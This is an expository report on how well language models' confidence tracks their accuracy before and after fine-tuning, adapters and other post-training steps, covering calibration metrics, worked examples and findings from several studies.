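# Does a language model's self-knowledge survive fine-tuning, adapters, distillation and quantization?

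## What self-knowledge is and how it is scored

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train it on trillions of tokens to make these predictions, which produces a base model. They then train it further to follow instructions, hold a conversation or reason before it answers. This later training is called post-training. A model's self-knowledge is its ability to tell what it knows from what it does not, and to predict or report its own behaviour and states.

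Large base models often have a usable amount of self-knowledge. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave such models multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and the probability a model assigned to an option roughly matched how often options with that probability were right. A team might rely on this by sending out answers to which its base model assigns a probability of at least 80% and passing the rest to a person. If the team then trains the model on its own support conversations, or compresses it to run on cheaper hardware, and accuracy stays the same or improves slightly, are answers given 80% probability still right about 80% of the time?

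*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports include dozens of benchmarks but no figure for how well the models' confidence matches their accuracy. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect of post-training on metacognitive abilities as "not yet well-established".

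### Knowing the answers and reporting on oneself

Self-knowledge covers two abilities, and there is no obvious reason why a model with one should have the other.

One kind of self-knowledge is a model's ability to tell which of its answers are right. Testing this requires an answer key and a confidence for each answer. The other kind is the introspective report, a statement by the model about its own behaviour ("I would not give in if a user pushed back") or its internal state. An answer key can't check such a report, so the tester has to measure the behaviour separately, or change the internal state and see whether the report changes too.

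Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did the second of these in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Lindsey added a pattern of activity representing a concept, such as text in capitals, to a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. Under Lindsey's strict definition, an introspective report must be accurate and depend causally on the state it describes, and the model must not have worked it out by reading its own earlier output. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state, not directly from the state itself. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for that last condition.

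Models' forecasts of their own behaviour look even weaker. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared models' predictions with their behaviour in nine evaluations and found a correlation of +0.04. The correlation rose to +0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at +0.28. Most of the information in the predictions was therefore not specific to the model making them.

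Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before answering, the probability that they knew the answer. They pointed out that here too, a model might only be learning which questions are hard for anyone. When they compared two models of about equal ability with different pretraining data, each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. The distinction hardly matters to a team that wants to know which answers to trust, since a good sense of which questions are hard is useful either way. But it matters a great deal for an introspective report, which is supposed to be about this model in particular.

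### Four places to read confidence

Confidence in an answer is a number between 0 and 1, and researchers get it from four places.

Token confidence comes from the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of its answer. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, but this penalizes long answers, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. For example, three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 have a product of 0.68 and a geometric mean of 0.88. Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem because the answer is a single letter. Kadavath and colleagues also used a variant they call P(True), in which they showed the model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability the model gave to "True".

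A model can word the same answer in several ways, so the probability of any one wording understates how sure the model is of the answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that could answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The paper therefore uses sampled confidence, which is measured by asking the model the same question many times with ordinary randomness, grouping the answers by meaning, and taking the share of the largest group. If seven answers in ten mean Paris, the confidence is 0.7. The drawback is that the model has to be run ten times.

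Stated confidence is the answer a model writes, such as "85%", when someone asks how sure it is. It works on any model, even one whose developer hides its probabilities, and it is the only one of the four that an ordinary user sees.

The last source is a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input and estimates whether the answer is right. Training it requires access to those activations and a set of questions with known answers. A good probe shows that the information is present inside the model, but not that the model uses it when it answers.

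### The training steps

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). Teams with little hardware often do this with a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them.

Preference tuning trains the model on pairs of answers to favour the better one in each pair. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. The reward can come from an automatic check, such as a unit test or a comparison with a known solution, or from a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. Training with such a second model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

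Developers add image input by connecting the language model to a network that turns pictures into inputs the model can process, and training on pictures with text. Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs or probabilities. Quantization stores the weights in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, and may involve no training.

Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is an example of how the steps fit together. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, two shorter stages that complete the base model, and then supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with automatic checks. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version used about 2.3 million worked examples for fine-tuning, 200,000 preference pairs for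 DPO and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the worked examples, so the fine-tuning was also distillation, and the labels overlap like this quite often. Because the institute released the model from every stage, outsiders can measure confidence before and after each one.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the ideal as

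P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

so that of 100 answers at 0.8, about 80 should be right. Discrimination is a different property: whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the level. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every single day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, has perfect calibration and no discrimination.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the first property. The tester sorts the N answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers n_b:

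ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

The best possible ECE is zero, but the value depends somewhat on how the answers are binned. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put the same number of answers in each bin, so ECE values from two papers are not always comparable.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

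AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ × P(c_right = c_wrong)

AUROC is 0.5 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect ranking. It depends only on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that keeps the order leaves it unchanged (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*).

The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

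Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. It also helps to count high-confidence errors, meaning wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, because they pass almost any threshold a team might set.

### One thousand questions, two outcomes

For example, a base model might answer 1,000 questions, 500 with a confidence of 0.9 and 500 with a confidence of 0.5. If 450 answers in the first group and 250 in the second are right, confidence equals accuracy in both groups, so ECE is 0. AUROC compares each of the 700 right answers with each of the 300 wrong ones, which makes 210,000 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 112,500 pairs and ties in 85,000. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (112,500 + 42,500) / 210,000, or about 0.74.

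The team then trains the model. To keep the example simple, training doesn't change which answers are right. In outcome A, the two confidence levels rise to 0.99 and 0.8. In outcome B, the model gives every answer a confidence of 0.95.

| | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | High-confidence errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.170 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Outcome A | 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.195 | 0.219 | 0.74 | 50 |
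| Outcome B | 0.95 throughout | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 300 |

By ECE the two outcomes look like a bad case and a slightly worse one. They are not alike at all. In outcome A the model still separates its safer answers from its shakier ones and has merely shifted both upwards, which a simple formula can reverse. Guo and colleagues describe a suitable one, Platt scaling. It converts a confidence to log-odds z, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and returns

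new confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b))

with a and b fitted on questions whose answers the team knows. Here a = 0.685 and b = −0.949 turn 0.99 back into 0.9 and 0.8 back into 0.5. The offset b is necessary. Temperature scaling, the more popular method, has only the one multiplier, and applied to these log-odds it can pull 0.8 towards 0.5 but never all the way.

No formula of this kind can repair outcome B, because it would have to turn the same 0.95 into 0.9 for some answers and 0.5 for others. At best, it can turn every 0.95 into 0.7, the overall accuracy. ECE then returns to 0, its value before training, so a team that tracked only ECE would think the repair had worked. But before training, the team could keep the 500 answers at 0.9 and be right on 90% of them. In outcome B, every answer has the same confidence, so the team can't use confidence to choose which 500 to keep and can expect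 to be right on 70% of them.

Splitting the Brier score into three terms shows the loss. The score equals reliability (the squared calibration gap) minus resolution (how far accuracy in the confidence groups spreads around overall accuracy) plus uncertainty (which depends only on overall accuracy). Uncertainty is 0.21 in all three rows of the table. Resolution is 0.04 before training and in outcome A, but 0 in outcome B. Rescaling confidence can remove the reliability term but can't restore the resolution lost in outcome B.

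Something close to the always-70% model occurs in practice. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared readouts on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. Stated confidence, once mapped to probabilities, had a better ECE than sampled confidence (0.037 against 0.070). But it stayed close to the average, with half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064), and sampled confidence had the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).

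Real training also changes which answers are right, which can move AUROC even when self-knowledge has barely changed. Liu and colleagues note that AUROC mixes the quality of the confidence with performance on the task. Psychologists have measures that try to separate the two, but these are hard to apply to open-ended answers. A small change in AUROC alongside a large change in accuracy may therefore not reflect a change in self-knowledge. But if AUROC falls from 0.74 to 0.5 while the same answers are right, task performance can't explain the fall, and that readout now ranks right answers above wrong ones no better than chance.

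### Why the readouts disagree

Another readout of the same model may still preserve the ranking. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, raw stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with the sampled and probe readouts (0.086), while those two agreed moderately with each other. Stated confidence also depended on how it was elicited. Asked for a number from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, but they passed on 26.8% of the same questions when passing was allowed and wrong answers were penalized. These were Qwen2.5 models of at most 7 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for much larger ones.

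One explanation is that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and then decide whether to show the answer to a user or withhold it. The ratings predicted that decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. In the four models without a reasoning stage, token confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for ratings on a labelled scale.

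Measurements of models' internal activations are consistent with this. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one probe to predict how often a model gets a question right and another to predict the confidence it will state. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's output correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy. The two probes relied on nearly perpendicular directions in the model's activations, so a change along one direction barely affects the other probe's output. A training step could plausibly flatten stated confidence, as in outcome B, without changing the accuracy signal.

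Readouts can also differ in their level of confidence. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on a model built for forecasting and two general-purpose models, and the probes had a much lower ECE than the models' stated confidence. The ECE gap alone doesn't show whether the stated confidence is only too high, as in outcome A, or also ranks the answers worse. Distinguishing the two requires comparing the readouts' AUROC as well.

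Token confidence also has a weakness, because it depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only that text. Across five instruction-tuned models, token confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a probability. Stated confidence scored 0.702, so the choice of prompt determined which of the two measures looked better. A team that tests its base model with bare questions and its finished assistant inside a chat prompt could therefore measure a gain or a loss that the training did not cause.

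## Measuring the base model first

A model that scores badly after fine-tuning may have scored just as badly before it. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply, and calibration on that option became much worse, because their models chose it too rarely. Putting 5 or even 20 solved examples in the prompt didn't help. These were base models, so post-training can't have been the cause. A team that fine-tunes such a model to sort support tickets, with "none of these" as one of the categories, could see the same bias and look for the cause in its training data.

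A score measured after training is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a model has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.08 after training, its calibration improved if the base model scored 0.15 on the same questions, but got worse if the base model scored 0.02.

### Multiple choice, P(True) and P(IK)

Much of the later work on base models starts from the experiments of Kadavath and colleagues, who tested four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. In the simplest experiment, the prompt listed the possible answers with letters, and the model only had to produce a letter. The largest models were well calibrated on BIG Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. They were also well calibrated on LogiQA, a set of logic questions they often got wrong, and on TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and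 improved further when the prompt included five solved examples. It was worse in BIG Bench's default format, where the options have no letters and the model has to write out its choice in full.

Picking a letter only requires a model to compare the options. P(True) is more demanding because the model sees a single proposed answer and has to assess whether it is right. When the proposed answers were a mix of correct options and randomly chosen wrong ones, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except near probabilities of 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

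The model found it harder to judge its own answers. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 50% for typical answers and was poorly calibrated. Solved examples improved calibration much more than AUROC. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, though more with trivia and arithmetic than with code or worked solutions. The task is probably hard partly because a model finds its own mistakes plausible. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models.

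P(IK), short for "I know", is a forecast that the model makes before there is any answer to judge. The researchers added an extra output to the model and sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions. They then trained the whole model so that the new output predicted the share of right answers. If 20 of the 30 were right, the target was two thirds. They trained one version on trivia alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, a task of guessing the last word of a passage. Neither version saw the maths word problems of GSM8K in training. The results for the largest model were:

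| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

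The arithmetic row shows that ranking can transfer much better than calibration. After training only on trivia, P(IK) already ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its probabilities were so far off that its Brier score was more than four times what it became after training on arithmetic. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained version gave low probabilities to nearly everything. Its Brier score there was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

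P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although training had used only bare questions. It was 18% for "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. Only a small part of P(IK) was specific to one model. In the comparison of two models with different pretraining data, one model's P(IK) averaged 0.463 on questions that only it got right and 0.408 on questions that only the other got right.

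As a baseline measure, P(IK) is closer to a probe than to a confidence the base model already gives. Training it changes the model's weights, so a team that wants to use it has to train it on a separate copy of the model.

The multiple-choice result seems to hold best for questions a model can answer from memory. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) repeated the single-letter test on open models from five providers, including base models. Across the models, ECE was much higher on grade-school maths and on GPQA, a set of expert science questions, than on MMLU.

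### Why predicting tokens could calibrate whole answers

Pretraining lowers cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. This rewards accurate probabilities for single tokens. A lettered answer is a single token, so it isn't very surprising that base models are calibrated on letters. Calibration is harder to explain when the model can word an answer in dozens of ways, because nothing in the loss refers to the answer's meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues proposed an explanation in November 2025.

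The argument starts from a model that is miscalibrated in a simple way. On some group of questions, its sampled confidence in its most likely answer is 70%, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss on these questions by multiplying the probability of every wording of that answer by 6/7 and the probability of everything else by 4/3, which would bring the answer's probability down to 60%. The average loss per question, counting only the part that depends on which answer is right, would fall from 0.696 to 0.673. The gain is small, but it takes only a very simple rule, which is to lower the confidence slightly whenever it is 70%.

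The same calculation works for any confidence c and accuracy a. Multiply the weight of every wording of the favourite answer by e^t, then rescale so that all the probabilities again add up to 1. The average loss changes by

ΔL(t) = log(c·e^t + 1 − c) − a·t

The slope of this curve at t = 0 is c − a. In the example it is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so the loss falls as t goes below zero. The curve is convex, so its lowest point is at t = 0 exactly when c = a, that is, when the model is calibrated.

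Nakkiran and colleagues prove the general version as their Theorem 7. A model is perfectly calibrated in its answers if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss, including adjustments that vary with the confidence level. They call the absence of any such improvement local loss optimality. The theorem holds for any model, any set of questions and any rule for grouping wordings, and they also prove a version for models that are only approximately calibrated.

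The theorem doesn't establish that real base models reach this state. That conclusion also requires assuming that pretraining has already found every reduction in loss that is easy to learn. This is plausible, and the paper cites a proof of a weaker statement in support. The assumption is much weaker than assuming that the model is as good as it could be, but it has to hold on each set of test questions, not just on the pretraining data as a whole.

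The adjustment also has to be easy to learn for a model that writes one token at a time. Suppose a base model gives "Paris" a 70% chance as the answer to a question about a capital, and 60% would be better. The model should multiply the probability of "Paris" as the first token by 6/7, and that of "Rome" by 4/3. It should leave the probability of a token such as "The" unchanged if "Paris" is still 70% likely after it. To do this, the model needs to estimate, before it writes anything, how likely each possible first token is to lead to the answer "Paris".

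Theorem 10 in the paper proves that a small circuit added to the model could make the adjustment, given such estimates at every point in the answer. The claim that training would find this adjustment remains a conjecture.

By this argument, a base model should be calibrated on a set of questions if it can predict from the question alone how its own answers will be distributed, whether or not those answers are right. For example, a model meets this condition if it correctly predicts that it will write "Paris" seven times in ten and "Rome" three times in ten.

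The theory covers calibration only, so a team has to measure discrimination separately.

### The test on open models

Nakkiran and colleagues then ran more than 650 evaluations on base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two maths datasets (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two factual ones (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA). Every prompt contained five examples, which showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for maths only, after writing out its reasoning. The researchers took 50 samples per question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered. For answers in full sentences, another language model extracted the core answer, and for the factual questions it also grouped answers with the same meaning.

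Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. Many instruction-tuned models were not, and most of those were overconfident. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after preference tuning or reinforcement learning, because neither minimizes cross-entropy loss on example text. Supervised fine-tuning does minimize it, and in the one model family where Nakkiran and colleagues compare the stages, the model with only supervised fine-tuning stayed better calibrated than the one that also had DPO. Even so, they blame "instruction-tuning procedures" in general in their ICLR 2026 abstract, after blaming reinforcement learning in the November version.

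Size made little difference to the calibration of base models that answered directly. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, and calibration did not improve with accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues had found the opposite for multiple choice. The two papers measure different kinds of confidence, so their results don't contradict each other. Size has no direct role in the theory for sampled confidence. A small model can be wrong most of the time and still be calibrated, provided its samples disagree often enough.

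The researchers also tested the condition about predicting one's own answers. They trained a rank-8 LoRA, which is a very small adapter, to take a GSM8K question and immediately produce the answers the base model would have given, in the same proportions. The adapter learned from the model's own samples, so this required no answer key. The gap between the adapter's predictions and the model's actual distribution of answers then measures how hard that distribution is to predict:

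gap = the adapter's loss on the model's answers − the entropy of those answers

Entropy is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, so a gap of zero means that the adapter predicts the answers as well as possible. Across five Qwen2.5 base models and three answer styles, a larger gap went with a larger calibration error, as the theory predicts. But the comparison has only 15 points, all from one dataset. Most of the points with large gaps came from models that reasoned before answering, so the correlation may largely reflect the difference between reasoning and answering directly.

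### Reasoning before the answer

Base models were calibrated on both maths datasets when they had to answer immediately, but writing out the reasoning first (chain-of-thought) made them poorly calibrated.

According to the theory, the miscalibration remains on problems that take several steps because the model can't predict its final answer until it has worked through them. This is also why reasoning helps. Giving more weight to every solution that ends in 42, for example, might lower the loss, but the model would have to predict at the first token which solutions end in 42, and that is hard to learn in training.

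The base models' underconfidence is more surprising. It arises because the tester scores the most common answer, not each sample. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 65% of its attempts and its wrong answers are spread across many different numbers. With 50 samples, the right number will almost certainly be the most common. Across many such problems, accuracy will be close to 100%, but confidence will be only about 65%. Nakkiran and colleagues saw this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer was nearly always right but often had a weak lead.

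A team that passes everything below 80% to a person would therefore waste a lot of that person's time on correct answers. It could also misjudge the effect of its training if the base model answers directly in the first test and the finished model reasons in the second, because the comparison would mix the effects of training and reasoning. The base model therefore needs a test in both styles. Someone should also read the samples, because some models, especially Qwen models, reasoned even when the examples showed one-word answers. In the maths runs, the researchers discarded direct answers with more than about 15 characters before the first line break.

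### Long answers

A base model's calibration on short answers may not carry over to long ones, and the 2026 evidence on this is mostly about other models. Müller and colleagues collected 685,000 responses to science and maths questions, with average lengths from 286 tokens on the easiest dataset to 2,403 on GPQA. They found that agreement between repeated samples was well calibrated, but stated confidence, P(True) and a method based on token probabilities were not. However, they left base models out of the long-answer experiment because those models didn't follow the task well enough, so it doesn't test whether base models stay calibrated on long answers.

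Müller and colleagues' result also looks better than Nakkiran and colleagues' result for instruction-tuned models, and the method may explain part of the difference. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the model judge each option separately as correct or incorrect, and many wrong options are probably easy to reject. One of their main summary figures is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which could be perfect even if the model's confidence were 20 points too high throughout.

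*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), an audit of deployed models, reports that agreement among a model's samples correlated positively with the correctness of its majority answer in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, but the rank correlation never exceeded 0.6. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples on a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Comparing samples can't reveal an error that a model makes every time. GPT-4.1 has had post-training, so these errors aren't evidence against the base-model result, but they are a reason to check agreement against an answer key before relying on it.

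For long free text, there is older and more direct evidence of poor calibration. Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about each next token. This uncertainty stays roughly level throughout human text, and it should also stay level in text that a calibrated model writes. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) showed that it rises as GPT-2 and an earlier kind of network write longer text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) found the same rise in newer models. The rise was about as steep in large models as in small ones on encyclopedia text and stories, though larger models did somewhat better on programming problems. Neither paper's entropy measure checks whether an answer is right, so a model could show this rise and still be well calibrated on trivia. A good calibration score on one-line answers is therefore weak evidence of good calibration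 over a page of text.

### What to record

The most useful baseline is a file with one row per question, holding the model's answer, whether it was right, and the confidence from each readout. A team can later use it to compute ECE with any binning, the Brier score, AUROC and the number of high-confidence errors, and to inspect the questions on which the trained model changed. It can't do any of this if it keeps only an average. The natural readout is token confidence for lettered questions and sampled confidence for open ones. P(True) is worth adding if the prompt includes solved examples, since without them a poor score is weak evidence about the model.

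The number of samples belongs in the file as well. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain that sampled confidence is biased upwards when the same samples both choose the answer and measure its share. If a model is evenly split between two answers, its true confidence is 50%. But in ten samples, one answer will usually lead by chance, and the leading answer's share averages 62%. With 50 samples, the average is 56%. If a team tests its base model with 50 samples and the finished model with 10 to save money, the finished model will look more confident on hard questions even if nothing has changed. Using the same number both times removes most of this problem. Wang and colleagues go further and choose the answer with one batch of samples, then measure its share in a second. They prove that this brings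 the measured calibration error closer to its true value on the hardest questions, where the top answers are nearly tied. In their tests on five commercial models, the method usually gave a lower calibration error than stated confidence did.

It is hard to keep the prompt the same before and after training. A base model often needs a few examples in its prompt to answer in the right form, and those examples also improve its calibration. The finished assistant will probably run without them. One solution is to test the model with and without examples, both before and after training, and compare results from the same prompt so that only the model differs.

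The choice of questions limits what the baseline can show. The theory applies to questions that resemble the pretraining data, and Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, where misconceptions are common in human writing. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on that dataset, but their models were shown the right answer among several options, and customers' questions don't come with options. A company's support questions may also differ from the pretraining data, for instance because they concern a product released after pretraining ended. In that case, good calibration on public trivia is little help, and the team needs its own questions with known answers. If it has questions but few answers, it can still run the adapter test, which roughly forecasts calibration without an answer key.

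## Supervised fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Many studies find that a model's calibration is worse after supervised fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning minimizes the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model is calibrated when this loss can't easily be reduced further. If so, a base model should be able to keep its calibration through fine-tuning.

Some of that evidence doesn't isolate supervised fine-tuning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found instruction-tuned models significantly worse calibrated than base models with or without the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns, so the prompt format can't be the whole explanation. But developers often put instruction-tuned models through preference tuning or reinforcement learning too, and those steps could have worsened calibration.

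Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tested fine-tuning alone. They trained LLaMA-7B, a base model, for three epochs (passes through the data) on either Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples that GPT-3 generated from 175 human-written tasks, or OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by thousands of volunteers. They cut both datasets to the same size and measured token confidence on ordinary text, names in Wikipedia passages and MMLU questions. Fine-tuning generally worsened calibration while accuracy stayed roughly stable, and Alpaca worsened it more than OpenAssistant did.

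Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca's lack of variety is the cause. Its responses cluster tightly when plotted by meaning, while OpenAssistant's are more spread out. This is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in tone, subject matter and authorship, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of variety. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) offers a related explanation, that fine-tuning makes the model's internal features less diverse.

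### Repeated passes over little data

The theory relates a model's calibration on a set of questions to its loss on those questions. Fine-tuning lowers the loss on the training examples, but it lowers the loss on new questions only if the model hasn't started to memorize those examples.

Suppose a model gets every training question right with a confidence of 0.9. Raising its confidence to 0.99 cuts the average training loss from 0.105 to 0.010, so training pushes its confidence up. But if the model is right on only 80% of new two-option questions, the same increase raises the loss on those questions from 0.545 to 0.929. The model is then well calibrated on the questions it has memorized but overconfident on new ones. Pretraining mostly avoids this because there is too much text for the model to memorize most of it.

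The timing of the damage fits this account. On MMLU, Zhu and colleagues' OpenAssistant model was better calibrated than the original LLaMA after one epoch, and its calibration worsened only in later epochs. *HypeLoRA* (Trojan and Gebala, 2026) reports that calibration worsened with longer training on two text-classification tasks, even while task scores were still improving. A team that stops training when accuracy peaks may therefore stop after calibration has begun to worsen.

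A model's ranking of its answers by confidence can change quickly too. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) followed models through ten epochs and found that the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) could fall by as much as 0.290 from one epoch to the next. PRR measures how well discarding the least confident answers removes the wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is perfect. The paper calls this calibration, but it is closer to what this report calls discrimination. Results also differed significantly between runs that were identical except for the random seed, so a single before-and-after comparison can mislead.

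### Facts the model lacks

A company that fine-tunes a model on its product manual is teaching the model new facts. According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), Zorik Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2024 that models learn examples with new facts more slowly and, once they have learned them, may make more errors about facts they already knew.

A popular explanation is that such examples teach a model to answer confidently whether or not it knows the answer. For instance, the model is trained to answer "Lisbon" when it does not know whether that is right.

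In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect and tested this explanation. They asked a model each question 20 times, with different examples in the prompt, and called a fact known if the model was always right and unknown if it never was. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on other known facts. Accuracy on those reached 93% within the first two epochs, while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When they trained on known facts alone, accuracy did not fall in this way.

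To find the cause, they invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model can't have known either kind, so if the harm came from learning to assert things it didn't know, both kinds should do similar harm. But with a million invented places, training on the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by up to 39 points, while training on the random identifiers lowered it by at most 4. With 10,000 invented places, the loss grew as the names came closer to real ones, from 2.1 points to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 across four degrees of resemblance.

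Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory that stores each answer under an internal representation of its subject. To a first approximation, learning a new fact changes the scores for an old one by

change in score = (push towards the new answer) × (overlap between the two subjects' representations)

Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also makes it more likely to place Milan in Greece, because it represents the two names similarly. The account also predicts that the model forgets a fact more easily if its answer was only slightly more probable than the alternatives. If so, the model's confidence before fine-tuning would help predict which answers are at risk.

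This is good evidence that interference causes most of the forgetting. It is weaker evidence against the idea that fine-tuning teaches assertion, because that idea mainly concerns questions the model could never answer, and the test questions all concerned facts it had known. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews earlier work reporting that fine-tuned models respond to questions they could never answer by imitating the answers that training gave for unknown facts. Both mechanisms could operate at once. Kaplan and colleagues also measured accuracy, not confidence, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model became less sure of the facts it was losing.

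A team that doesn't need the model to learn new facts can avoid most of this forgetting by training only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. When Kaplan and colleagues did this, the model learned the question format but almost none of the unknown facts, and it kept 93% accuracy on the held-out known facts.

### Facts the model already knows

Fine-tuning only on things the model already knows, the obvious remedy, can worsen its calibration. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and varied the share of questions the model could already answer while keeping the amount of data the same. Calibration got worse as the share of known questions rose.

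When the model was trained on known questions, its test accuracy stopped rising after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept climbing. It had little left to learn about which option was right, so it could lower the loss further only by becoming more confident. When it was trained on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well after training on known questions, with an AUROC of 0.77 at step 600, compared with 0.85 after training on unknown questions. With known questions, average confidence was above 85% for both right and wrong answers.

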